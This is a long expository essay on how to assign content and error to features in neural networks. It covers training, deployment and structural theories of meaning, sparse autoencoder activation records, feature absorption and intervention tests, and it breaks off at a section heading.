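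Many chatbots go through a second stage of training called fine-tuning. In the best-known version, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and an algorithm adjusts the model towards answers that the second network scores highly. Williams argues that the meaning of an answer helps to shape the weights at this stage, because raters mark down false answers for being false. Such a model can acquire the task of answering truly, which strengthens the case that its features track capitals and not just text about capitals. Coelho Mollo and Millière defend a similar view in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), they also allow that some models can refer to the world in limited domains without such feedback.

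However, raters can only mark down falsehoods they notice. If they haven't heard about Kraków either, they will reward "Warsaw". Williams could answer that truth still explains most of the rewards, just as flies explain why frogs kept snapping at specks even though some specks weren't flies. This answer is weakest for obscure facts, where raters know least and fine-tuning may mostly reward answers that sound right.

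### What people deploy it for

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for a 2026 philosophy conference, argues against relying on history at all. Etiological functions are those that come from a thing's causal history. People's intentions may instead determine what a network is for, because networks are artefacts. On this proposal, a system has the deployment function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. For example, if a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, the chatbot has that function even if the company trained it only to predict tokens.

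This account has to be extended from whole systems to their parts. Hurshman (2024) argued that the parts of an opaque network can't get functions from engineers' intentions, because engineers don't know what the parts do. The abstract's counterexample is ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. The Romans couldn't have known about the plates. According to the abstract, the minerals still had the function of forming plates, because that is how they contributed to what the builders wanted. In general, a component has the function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F, even if nobody knows the component exists.

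A supporter of Hurshman might say that forming plates was a lucky effect. A farmer wants a good harvest, and earthworms help by loosening the soil, but it sounds odd to say that the worms are there for that. A defender of the principle could restrict it to parts of things that people make, which would cover both the minerals and a network's features.

The abstract sets three requirements for a notion of function to explain content. It must be normative, so that a part that fails to make its usual contribution is malfunctioning and not merely doing something else. It must also allow for misrepresentation and be relevant to what interpretability researchers want to explain. Functions that come from training meet the first two requirements but, according to the abstract, not the third. Researchers want to predict failures and make models more useful, so they judge a model by what people use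 it for now, regardless of what its training rewarded.

This describes much of the research fairly, though a model's training history can matter to it too. If a question-answering model invents facts, the fact that its developers trained it to continue text plausibly helps explain why. Someone who thinks a model's function comes from its use in deployment can accept that explanation, because training can cause a failure without being what makes it a failure.

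A more awkward consequence of tying content to use is that a feature's content can change while the network stays the same. Suppose a school uses a model to teach geography, and a novelist uses the same weights to write about a Poland whose capital is Kraków. A firing that helps produce "Kraków" could be an error at the school and correct for the novelist. That may be acceptable, since a column of mercury can serve as a thermometer or a pressure gauge. It is harder to accept when someone uses a model to spread convincing lies, because a firing that helps the model name the wrong capital would then count as correct.

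The dispute is partly about whether researchers may choose the model's task. Williams reports that Harding (2023), who has proposed tests for what a model's states represent, is willing to stipulate the task, whereas Williams looks for one that doesn't depend on human interpretation. Either way, the whole system's task doesn't determine what each part contributes. A feature could help a model answer questions by tracking Poland's capital or by tracking what people say about it, and both would help equally on nearly every question.

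### Matching relations

On structural accounts, a set of internal states represents something at least partly because relations among the states match relations among the things represented. There has to be a way of pairing each state a with a thing f(a) so that

if a stands in relation R to b, then f(a) stands in relation S to f(b)

On a map, both relations are distances. In a language model, R might be the closeness of two activation patterns and S the similarity of two colours. Abdou and colleagues (2021) studied the patterns that words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive" produced in models trained on text. They found a modest match between the similarities among the patterns and those among the colours. Anders Søgaard has used evidence of this kind to argue that such models can represent the world.

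Williams thinks a match proves little by itself, because matches are easy to find. For example, distances between states of a frog's brain might happen to mirror distances between asteroids in another galaxy. He therefore adds two conditions. The system's later processing must respond to the internal relation, which rules out relations such as slight colour differences between neurons. The match must also help explain why the system succeeds at its task, which rules out the asteroids.

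An experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) suggests that language models can meet the first condition. In certain layers, the models they studied turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" by adding a particular vector to the activations. When the researchers added the same vector where a model would otherwise have written "China", the model tended to write "Beijing". The method had no effect in 37% of cases.

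The second condition is harder to test, because the structure of text resembles the structure of the world. Words for similar colours occur in similar sentences, so activations that mirror how the words are used will also mirror how the colours are related. Williams proposes changing the activations to fit one structure better than the other and seeing which change helps the model more. This would be possible where patterns of word use differ from the facts. "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", although Canberra is the capital. Helping would mean predicting text better for a model that has only been pre-trained, and answering more accurately for one that has also been fine-tuned.

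Chen and colleagues (2023) ran part of such a test. They pushed the activations for city names away from values that matched the cities' real coordinates, and two models' answers about which countries the cities were in became less accurate. But they didn't test a rival structure based on word use. They also scored the answers for truth, although by Williams's standard both models' only task was to predict text.

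### Features as neighbours

Holists about meaning hold that a word's meaning depends partly on its relations to other words. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, defends a holist interpretation of language models, which place words with similar meanings near each other. Researchers commonly judge how similarly two models capture a word's meaning by how much the word's nearest neighbours overlap between them. This suggests that a model represents a word's meaning by the word's neighbours rather than its exact position.

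Sparse autoencoders seem to support a rival view, that each feature has its own meaning and a word's meaning is built from the meanings of its features. The activations for "king", for example, might be a sum of features for *royal*, *masculine* and *leader*. Grindrod replies that parts of an activation pattern need not be parts of a meaning. Suppose someone prints every English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts each sheet into ten columns. Many columns will recur, and combining them will reproduce many words, but we learn nothing from the columns about what the words mean.

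Real features don't look much like basic meanings either. Grindrod examines the word "growing" in a sentence from the opening paragraph of *Moby-Dick*, an unusually clean example with only four noticeably active features. One is for forms of the word "grow", one for words ending in "-ing", one for words that predict "me" or "I", and one for verbs to do with the body. The first accounts for most of the word's meaning, but it is hardly simpler than the meaning it is supposed to explain. The largest dictionary he mentions has 34 million features, far more than there are words to explain.

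He also describes a problem called feature absorption. A feature for women's names and a feature for the name "Lily" would both fire at "Lily". Because autoencoder training penalises activity, the autoencoder may instead learn a feature for women's names other than "Lily". This is the disjunction problem in reverse, since the feature's content may contain an exception rather than an "or". If a feature labelled "women's names" doesn't fire at "Lily", either it is in error or it correctly represents every woman's name except "Lily". Researchers have reason to attribute this case to the autoencoder's loss, so it may not be evidence of how the language model treats "Lily".

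Grindrod concludes that features belong beside words in a single network of neighbours. On this view, a horse feature gets its content from its closeness to neighbours such as "mare" and "saddle". Firing at a cow doesn't change those neighbours, so the feature keeps its content when it misfires. The view requires features to be countable, which is a problem if features are directions, because there is always a third direction between any two. Grindrod answers that the directions in between needn't be meaningful. The features for Helen Keller and Jane Goodall lie close together in one model, but we shouldn't expect to find a meaningful feature halfway between them.

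Williams and colleagues note that researchers get coarser or finer features depending on how they set up the autoencoder, and they doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network up. If a feature's neighbours determine its content, and the researchers' setup determines its neighbours, then the setup helps to determine its content. A holist could avoid this conclusion by counting only neighbours that the model has regardless of the dictionary, such as its words.

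### How much the relations settle

Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, tries to measure how far a network's internal relations determine what its parts represent. A string of bits can be a picture or a piece of music, depending on the program that reads it. Lässig calls a representation R ambiguous to the extent that it leaves its interpretation I open, and measures this as

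ambiguity = H(I | R)

which is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about I once R is known. If it is zero, only one interpretation is left.

He trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, shuffled each network's ten output neurons, and tried to recover which neuron stood for which digit. His only evidence was a ten-by-ten table showing how similar each neuron's incoming weights were to every other neuron's. He tried all 3,628,800 possible orders of this table and chose the one that best matched an average table from five networks whose order he knew.

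For networks trained with dropout, a method that randomly switches off neurons during training, the match was right every time. For networks with ordinary training, it was right 38% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Both kinds of network recognised digits about equally well. By Lässig's measure, no ambiguity remained in the dropout networks. In the others, the result guarantees a reduction of only about 12%, from 3.3 bits to at most 2.9. When he used only two of the output neurons, the method did no better than chance, because the similarity between two neurons is the same in both directions. Accuracy relative to chance rose as he added neurons.

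This is good evidence that a neuron's place in a pattern can identify it. The neuron also keeps that place when it misfires, because a badly written 7 that activates the neuron for 1 doesn't change any weights. But Lässig was choosing among ten interpretations, which he got from networks whose outputs he already understood. The table can't show whether a neuron represents the number seven, the numeral 7 or a shape that most written 7s share, because all three would have the same place in the pattern.

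Lässig grants that he measured ambiguity only within a known context, which includes the dataset, but argues that the context can be recovered too. A decoder could tell with 99.8% accuracy, from the weights, whether a dropout network had learned digits or pictures of clothing. This narrows the possible interpretations, but it doesn't help decide whether a feature represents a numeral or the numeral's usual shape.

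Landau and Keren object to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis on the grounds that similar geometry across models doesn't determine what the models represent. Their objection applies here too, because if all of Lässig's networks mistook the same 7s for 1s, the mistake would help shape the pattern they share. Landau and Keren suggest asking which later parts of a network use a shared pattern, and how it contributes to success and failure at particular tasks. They also question whether it makes sense to assess content without reference to a task.

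It is also unclear how much large models have in common. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), the agreement that remained was mostly local. Models still agreed about which inputs are close neighbours, but there was little evidence that they share an overall arrangement. Two models might both place horses next to donkeys, for example, but disagree about whether horses are nearer to tractors or to trees. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim Aristotelian and say that it refines the Platonic hypothesis without refuting it. In *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues rank the ways in which models can agree from weak to strong. They find that the hypothesis claims agreement of the strongest kind based on evidence of a much weaker kind.

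Critics also disagree about what the models are supposed to be converging on, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds no consensus. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models trained on different kinds of data share structure but rejects the Platonic explanation. That explanation appeals to a probability distribution over events in the world, and the paper argues that representations could not converge to a distribution because a distribution isn't a representation.

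Grindrod compares meanings by comparing neighbours, so agreement about neighbours is roughly what his holism needs. But that agreement doesn't connect the neighbours to anything outside the models. Goldstein and Levinstein say of structural theories in general that several different sets of things could stand in the same relations, so structure alone may not determine which of them a state refers to.

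### The moon landing of 1958

Suppose developers train a model only to continue text and then deploy it to answer questions. The model has a feature labelled "Apollo 11", after the 1969 mission that first put people on the moon. A user asks who commanded the 1958 moon landing. There was no such landing, but the feature fires and the model answers "Neil Armstrong".

If the feature's content comes from training, this firing may have been correct. The feature developed because firing at passages like this one helped the model predict what came next. People who write about the first moon landing and get the year wrong usually mean Apollo 11, and the text that follows may well mention Armstrong. The answer misleads the user but could be a very good prediction. It would be a poor one if the question came from a novel about a secret landing in 1958 with a different commander. Fine-tuning would strengthen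 the case for calling the firing an error if the raters had checked the dates.

If a feature's content comes from deployment, the model's training doesn't matter. The model's function is to answer factual questions, and it answered this one badly. But the feature may still have worked correctly. The user may have been thinking of Apollo 11 and misremembered the year, in which case the feature identified the right event and the model's mistake was not correcting the date. The model would probably need the same feature to answer correctly that nobody landed on the moon in 1958 and that the first landing was in 1969. A researcher would have to find out how the feature contributes to good answers before concluding that it failed here.

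On a structural account, the feature is still about Apollo 11 when it fires on the question about 1958, because it still has the same neighbours, such as Armstrong and the lunar module. This helps explain why the model named Armstrong and not some other commander. But a match between two sets of relations doesn't include a rule about when a feature should fire, so the account can't be used to judge whether this firing was a mistake. Williams's version can, but only because it adds a task, and the judgement then depends on whether that task is to predict text or to answer questions.

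A model that had read a popular novel about the 1958 landing might have a separate feature for it. That feature could have neighbours much like Apollo 11's, including a commander, a rocket and a date. A purely structural account would give the two features contents of the same kind, and the arrangement need not indicate that only one of the events took place. (Non-relational theories would find nothing odd in this.)

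The structural account therefore seems the most helpful for identifying what the feature is about, and deployment gives the most sensible standard for judging the answer. A researcher can use both, but a wrong answer from the model still isn't enough to show that the feature was wrong.

### Borrowed meaning

A sceptic might accept all this and still say that the content was never the network's own. In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked how the meaning of symbols could be intrinsic to a system rather than, in Goldstein and Levinstein's paraphrase, "just parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Words on a page have meaning only because people give it to them, and the same might be true of a feature labelled "Apollo 11".

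The best-known version of this doubt is a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020). Two people on separate islands exchange messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, and eventually starts replying in place of one of them. It can reply sensibly about coconuts even though it has no way to connect the word to a coconut. If the other islander then invents a catapult and asks about it, Bender and Koller expect the octopus not to know how to answer. The octopus's messages seem to have meaning only for the islander who reads them.

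Goldstein and Levinstein reply that causes can be indirect. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing shapes a model's activations, so a causal chain runs from the animals to the activations. Representation may not require the represented thing to be a cause at all. A barometer can represent a coming storm even though the storm doesn't cause the reading, because a drop in air pressure causes both. A sceptic can object that the chain from cats to models passes through human minds, which supposedly supply the meaning. But most people alive today also learned about Apollo 11 from other people, and their thoughts are about it without anyone having to interpret them.

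Goldstein and Levinstein also suggest that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. They admit that there is little direct evidence that language models do this, and they have no firm opinion about the octopus. They add that even if the sceptic were completely right, the conclusion would apply only to models limited to text, and many models now take in images too.

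Another version of the doubt is that a network's states, like a string of bits, mean nothing until somebody chooses how to read them. Lässig replies that his decoders discover a pattern already in the network, whereas the rules for reading an image file are a convention. His results show that the choice of reading isn't arbitrary, at least for the dropout networks. But the content may still not be original, because a pattern could allow very few readings and still mean nothing without an interpreter.

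Defenders of deployment functions can accept that a feature's meaning is borrowed, since they already hold that its content comes from people's intentions. A feature with borrowed meaning can still be wrong, just as a signpost is wrong if it points drivers to the wrong town. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* asks what is gained by showing that a model's states refer to things if that isn't evidence of understanding. For someone who labels features, it would give a standard for judging when a firing is wrong, whether or not the model understands anything.

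If a feature's content is borrowed, the people who label it could also be mistaken, because the content may be borrowed from someone else. A tourist who misreads a signpost doesn't change what it means. Likewise, if the Apollo 11 feature borrows its content from the writers of the training text or from the model's users, a researcher who labels it "Cold War rockets" may be wrong.

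## Activation records: how often features fire without what their labels name

If a label is only a researcher's estimate of what a feature is about, it can be checked by looking at when the feature fires. Researchers have done this for several language models and found that features sometimes fire when the thing their label names is absent, and sometimes fail to fire when it is present. These failures are easier to count than to explain, because a false activation might come from a wrong label, a feature with several triggers, a fault in the sparse autoencoder or a mistake by the network.

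### Precision, recall and rare things

A label's precision and recall are conditional probabilities. If T means that the thing the label names is present and F means that the feature fires,

precision = P(T | F)

recall = P(F | T)

Anthropic calls precision "specificity", but in medicine that word usually means the share of people without a disease who test negative. A feature can score very well on the medical measure and still have very low precision.

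Suppose that a feature fires on 90% of texts about the Golden Gate Bridge and on 1% of all other texts, and that one text in 10,000 is about the bridge. In a million texts, 100 are about the bridge, and the feature fires on 90 of them. It also fires on 9,999 of the other 999,900, so

precision = 90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

More than 99% of the feature's firings are false activations, even though it fires on only 1% of the texts that aren't about the bridge. To reach 90% precision, it could fire on only about one in 100,000 of those texts, or 10 in total.

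If half the texts in a test were about the bridge, the same feature's precision would be 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.01), or about 99%. A precision figure therefore means little unless we know how common what the label names was in the test.

Low precision doesn't show that the label is wrong, either. In the first test, a firing raises the chance that a text is about the bridge from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 112. What the false activations have in common can matter more than how many there are. If the 9,999 other texts that the feature fires on are all about suspension bridges, there is probably a better label, but there may not be one if they have nothing in common.

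### Strong and weak firings

Single neurons are hard to label precisely. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If its label named only one of these, many of its activations would count as false.

This was one reason for trying sparse autoencoders. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied one to a single-layer model, and by Anthropic's account it decomposed 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. To measure precision, they chose features that matched easily recognised sets of tokens, such as Arabic script, and calculated how likely those tokens were when the matching feature was active. Arabic characters can be identified by their script, so nobody had to judge what a text was about.

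That method doesn't work for a feature like "brain sciences". Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, therefore had Claude 3 Opus rate how well texts matched the labels of four features from Claude 3 Sonnet: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. It rated about 1,000 firings of each feature on a scale from irrelevant to a clean match. The texts that strongly activated a feature all fitted its label well, but the fit got worse as the firings got weaker. The bridge feature fired weakly at other San Francisco landmarks, and the transit feature fired weakly at instructions about which holes to use when assembling parts.

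Templeton and colleagues chose these four features because they were easy to interpret, so the results don't show how precise a typical feature is. But randomly sampled features were more specific than randomly sampled neurons from the previous layer.

The paper suggests several explanations for the weak firings. A firing's strength might reflect how confident the model is that the bridge is present, or how closely the text is related to the bridge. The autoencoder might separate features badly, the network's own directions might interfere with each other, or the label might be slightly wrong. The paper doesn't decide between these, but they lead to different predictions. If strength reflects confidence, the feature should fire weakly on a vague phrase like "that big bridge in California" and not on text plainly about Alcatraz. If it reflects relatedness, Alcatraz should activate the feature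 however clear the text is. Interference should depend on which other features are active and how much their directions overlap with the bridge feature's, even if their topics have nothing to do with San Francisco.

Researchers can remove many false activations by ignoring weak firings. Suppose a higher threshold for the bridge feature in the worked example keeps 60 of the 90 correct firings and only 6 of the 9,999 false ones. Precision rises from 0.9% to 91%, while recall falls from 90% to 60%. Templeton and colleagues don't think very weak firings mean much, and they point out that strong ones have the most influence on what the model does. This is a reasonable defence of the label, but it also means that the number of false activations depends on how strong an activation must be for researchers to count it as a firing.

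### Other languages, pictures and bugs

Some activations look false only because the feature's label is too narrow. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and in every case the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. It also fired on photographs of the bridge. These activations would count as false if the feature were labeled "the words *Golden Gate Bridge*" rather than "the Golden Gate Bridge".

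The photographs are especially good evidence because Templeton and colleagues trained the autoencoder only on text. That training can't have taught it to group pictures of the bridge with sentences about the bridge, so the connection must already have been in Claude.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" tests another feature by changing one thing at a time. The feature fired at a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in Python code, which suggested the label "typos". But it didn't fire on typos in English prose, and it did fire on similar bugs in two other programming languages and on code that divided by zero, which contains no typo. Together, these results showed that "typos" was the wrong label, and the paper settles on "code error". Under the label "typos", the division by zero would have counted as a false activation and the English typos as misses, and both would have looked like faults in the feature.

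### Silent features

A feature can have high precision and still miss nearly everything it is supposed to detect. *Circuits Updates*, from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, found that three of these four features mostly did not fire, even though the test was lenient. A feature passed if it fired anywhere in a 128-token snippet, but the tourist attractions feature didn't fire at all on a passage about Angkor Wat.

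Other features covered some of the gaps. One fired near the word "brain", where the brain sciences feature often didn't. A feature for the history of tourist attractions fired in every snippet that the judge rated as highly relevant to tourist attractions. So Claude may represent a broad topic with a family of features, each labelled too broadly. The dictionaries were also incomplete. Claude could name all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary.

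Vague labels make recall hard to interpret. If the "brain sciences" feature is really about popular books on the brain, it was right to ignore a technical passage on axons. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided this problem by leaving labels out of the test. They collected 15 passages that activated a feature, asked a language model to write ten more like them, and counted how many of the new passages activated it. (Jing Huang and colleagues had earlier tested descriptions of neurons by generating text from the descriptions, which tests the description and the neuron together.)

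One study tested 2,061 features of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. Most fired reliably on new passages, but a good label did not guarantee this. Of the 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on a standard test, 82 fired on no more than half of the new passages, including 23 that fired on no more than a fifth.

The new passages might have been bad imitations, so Tian and colleagues asked people to compare them with the originals without telling them which were which. The raters judged 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its usual examples, compared with 83% of the passages that had activated it. Bad imitation therefore probably doesn't explain most of the failures. The features may still respond to something that people don't notice, in which case their contents are narrower than anyone thought and not firing was correct.

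The test also left out many features. Tian and colleagues started with 10,000 and excluded those that fired too rarely or stopped firing in shortened passages. The results therefore apply to fairly common features that need little context.

Average recall was lower for larger dictionaries, falling from between 0.92 and 0.94 for those with about 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with about a million. All of these dictionaries described the same layer of the same model, so the difference can't be due to the model.

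### Absorption

One reason features miss cases is feature absorption. Grindrod gives the example of a feature for women's names that does not fire on "Lily". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) explain in *A is for Absorption* how training a sparse autoencoder causes absorption.

Every occurrence of the word "short" is also an occurrence of a word that starts with S. Suppose that a network has a direction for "starts with S" and another for "short", that they are perpendicular and of length one, and that the network adds them together when it reads "short". A dictionary that keeps them separate needs two active features, each at strength 1. Another dictionary could have a "short" feature that points along the sum of the two directions, and then it would need only that one, at strength √2. With λ as the weight on the sparsity penalty, the costs are

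separate features: λ(1 + 1) = 2λ

combined feature: λ√2 ≈ 1.41λ

Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, so training favours the one with the lower sparsity penalty. In that dictionary, the "starts with S" feature can't fire on "short", because the reconstruction would then include the "starts with S" direction twice.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, more general one, the autoencoder's version of the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific one was present, even though the general feature was present too.

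Chanin and colleagues then found the same thing in Gemma 2 2B. One feature fires on most words that start with S but not on "short", which activates a different feature instead. Gemma can still give the first letter of "short", and a probe can still read that letter from the same activations. The "short" feature contains some of the "starts with S" direction. Switching this feature off had by far the largest effect on Gemma's answer, and that effect disappeared once they removed the "starts with S" part from the feature.

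The evidence about the cause of this failure is unusually good. The network encoded the first letter of "short" and used it, so the autoencoder was at fault. Someone who looked only at the "starts with S" feature might have concluded that Gemma didn't encode that letter.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds trained by others. They also found that autoencoders allowing only a few features to be active at once tend to have high precision and low recall, while those allowing many tend to have the reverse. A researcher can therefore get more or fewer false activations from the same network by choosing a different autoencoder, so it is risky to treat any particular false activation as the network's own mistake.

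### Coffee, poison and climate change

Ronge and colleagues stress-tested features in Llama 3.1 and found that false activations can be varied. Their best coffee feature did well on sentences they wrote in four grades of relevance to coffee, from quantum physics to a cappuccino in a coffeehouse. Both its average and its maximum activation rose with each grade.

Other features matched their labels less well. One, labeled "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts", also fires on "morsel" and "morals". Ronge and colleagues conclude that it refers to the letters "mor", just as the feature that fires on "coffin" refers to "coff". The label "mor" fits the firings better, and it is unlikely that Llama is misidentifying "morsel" as a reference to Morocco.

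The firing could also be a reasonable prediction that turned out to be wrong. A language model processes text from left to right, so if it receives "coffin" in two pieces, it has to process "coff" before it receives the rest of the word, and "coffee" would be a plausible continuation. Changing the preceding words can test whether the feature responds to this prediction or to the letters. A prediction of "coffee" should be much weaker after "at the funeral they lowered the" than after "she poured me a cup of", whereas a letter detector should fire equally after both.

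A feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" does not fire on the word "coffee" alone, but it does fire after phrases like "cup of" and "drank", even when the next word is "poison". If the feature represents something like *what someone drinks*, then its firing in the "poison" case is not a false activation.

Ronge and colleagues also compared five features from the same layer whose labels all mention coffee. For each feature, they chose ten words or phrases that closely fitted its label, such as "Pinot Noir" for the feature about wine and coffee. The matching feature responded more strongly than the other four on only two of the five lists. These labels suggest distinctions that the features don't make. If the "coffee culture" feature fires on a text about coffee beans, the activation may be false under its own label but correct under its neighbour's.

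The most extreme case is a feature labelled "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts", which fires on about 97% of all tokens. Even if it fires on every mention of climate change, its precision can't be much higher than the share of tokens that concern the subject. If that share is one in a thousand, precision is at most about 0.1%. The label may describe only the feature's strongest firings. Other features fire far more strongly on the start-of-text marker than on any ordinary word, but their labels don't mention the marker.

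Ronge and colleagues chose these examples and don't estimate how common such features are. They argue that, for safety-critical uses, even a few easily found failures are a cause for concern. That is fair, but we can't infer from chosen examples whether a label picked at random is likely to be wrong.

### Good labels for random networks

High precision and recall aren't enough to show that a network has learned to represent anything. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that automatically written labels can score well even on random structure, citing Heap and colleagues (2025).

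A language model with random weights has learned nothing, but it still begins by turning the word "coffee" into the same list of numbers every time. An autoencoder trained on the model's activations could learn a feature that fires at "coffee" and almost nowhere else. The label "coffee" would then have nearly perfect precision and recall, even though the model never learned to use the feature.

If a feature's content depends on training or on success at a task, a random network's coffee feature isn't about coffee, but it could still have a better activation record than a trained network's coffee feature. So researchers need to compare trained and random networks before they attribute a feature to learning. The comparison should matter most for features that respond to a single word. A random network seems unlikely to have one feature that fires on both a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge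 and a Russian sentence about it, because the two inputs share no tokens.

### Finding the cause of a false activation

The table lists each explanation of a false activation or a silence, with the evidence that would favour it and the clearest example from these studies.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it | Clearest example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Another short label predicts firings better, even on texts designed to separate the two | "Typos" for the code error feature |
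| Several triggers | The triggers form separate groups with nothing relevant in common | The neuron for citations and Korean text |
| Fault of the autoencoder | A probe, or an autoencoder with other settings, gives a different reading of the same activations | Silence at "short" |
| Mistake by the network | A probe gives the same wrong reading, and the network's output is wrong in a matching way | None |

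None of the studies has a clear example of the last kind, but they weren't designed to find such mistakes, so this doesn't show that networks rarely make them. Most compare a feature's firings with a text, and only Chanin and colleagues also checked in detail whether the network had the relevant information and used it.

To find a mistake by the network, researchers would need inputs that it gets wrong. Suppose an image classifier's horse feature fires on a picture of a cow at night. Researchers could train a probe to detect horses, using pictures in which they had labeled every cow "not a horse". If the probe still detected a horse in the night picture, a faulty autoencoder would be a less likely explanation. If the classifier also labeled the picture "horse", the firing would look like part of a real mistake. If it labeled the picture "cow", later layers might have corrected the feature's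 error, or the feature might never have meant *horse*.

Researchers can separate "horse" from "horse-shaped thing" only with horses that don't look like horses, or with other things that do. More pictures of the same kind wouldn't help. Similarly, Joshi and colleagues point out that nobody can test whether sentiment varies independently of topic without cases in which one changes and the other doesn't. Such tests would show only what triggers the feature. To tell whether firing on the cow was a mistake, researchers would also have to find out how the rest of the classifier uses the firing.

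## Intervention experiments: making a feature fire without its referent

The most direct way to find out how a network uses a feature is to make the feature fire. Suppose researchers show an image classifier a picture of a teapot and raise its horse feature to the value it usually has for horses. If the classifier answers "horse", its later layers are using the firing as a sign of a horse. If it still answers "teapot", they may not be using the feature, no matter how closely its past firing matched the label.

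When a horse feature fires without intervention at a cow in the dark, researchers have to work out whether a horse-like outline, the darkness or something else triggered it. In the teapot case, they know the cause because they made the feature fire themselves. That also makes it less clear that the network has made a mistake.

### Three criteria and their tests

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding took these criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science, where versions of them are widely accepted, and devised a test for each.

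The test for information is a probe. If Z is the property and h the activations, a probe's average loss on new examples sets a lower limit on the mutual information:

I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − loss

For example, if half the pictures show horses, H(Z) is 1 bit. If a probe's average loss is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about whether there is a horse.

To test whether a network uses its information about a property, researchers blur that information and see whether the network does worse. They change the activations so that probes for the property become less certain, while probes for other properties give nearly the same readings. This is evidence of use only if the network gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model has read "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If it was using the information that "man" is singular, blurring that information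 should bring the two probabilities closer together. If the model switched to "was", its prediction might be worse, but that wouldn't be evidence that it had been using grammatical number, because "was" is also singular.

Nobody knows exactly how the later layers extract the information, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. The intervention should increase the uncertainty of every successful probe that plausibly works the way the later layers do. She suggests preferring linear probes that are as small as possible, but treats both preferences as open to revision.

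Her test for misrepresentation starts with a mistake the network has already made. In her invented example, the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher shifts the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun, without changing other properties. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activations misrepresented the word.

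For the cow at night, researchers would shift the activations towards "not a horse" and see whether the classifier's answer changed from "horse" to "cow". This is better evidence of a mistake than a record of when the feature fires. But the researchers have to choose the property and the task before they start. If they tested for "horse or cow at night", there would be nothing to correct, because the picture fits that description. The test therefore doesn't solve the disjunction problem, and Harding says her criteria do little to settle exactly what a state represents.

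Forcing a feature to fire at a teapot is the reverse of a correction, because it moves the activations away from the truth. Harding's framework also allows for this kind of intervention. Researchers can use a proposed explanation of the network to predict how the output should change when they alter a property, then check the prediction. A forced firing therefore directly tests whether the network uses the feature to produce its output.

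### Swapping and erasing

A common way to alter a property is to run the network on two inputs that differ only in that property and copy activations from one run into the other. For example, the inputs might be two sentences that are identical except that one says "she" and the other says "he". This works for simple sentences, but it is hard to find two photographs that differ only in whether they show a horse.

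Harding adds that the method assumes the copied activations are correct. If the network had misread the second input too, researchers would be replacing one mistake with another. The method shows how the network would have behaved in the state it was in for the second input, but testing for misrepresentation requires knowing how it would have behaved if it had represented the original input correctly.

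Another method, iterative null-space projection, erases a property. Researchers train a linear probe for the property, remove from the activations everything that the probe reads, and train a new probe on what is left. They repeat this until no linear probe succeeds. If a probe reads a single direction w of length one, the erasure is

h′ = h − (w · h)w

and the probe's reading of h′ is zero. Harding objects that this can also change the readings for other properties. If another probe reads a direction u, its new reading is

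u · h′ = u · h − (w · h)(u · w)

Suppose the directions for horses and cows overlap by 0.2. If the horse reading is 10 and the cow reading is 5, erasing "horse" also lowers the cow reading to 5 − 10 × 0.2 = 3. If the classifier then does worse, the researchers can't tell which change was responsible. Superposition makes some interference of this kind unavoidable.

Harding's test requires only that the probes become less certain, but the projection makes them as uncertain as possible. The method is still too weak in one respect, because it removes only what linear probes can read. Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues, who introduced it in 2020, found that a non-linear probe could still recover the property afterwards.

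Harding still thinks the method can provide rough evidence that a network uses a property. Researchers can strengthen that evidence by also erasing the same number of randomly chosen directions. If the random erasure does as much damage, the original result is weak evidence that the network uses the property. She also suggests a gentler method that adjusts the activations in small steps and penalises any step that changes the readings of other probes. No experiment can control for every property, and sometimes two properties may be impossible to separate. In that case, she says, there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent.

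### Whether a representation must be able to be wrong

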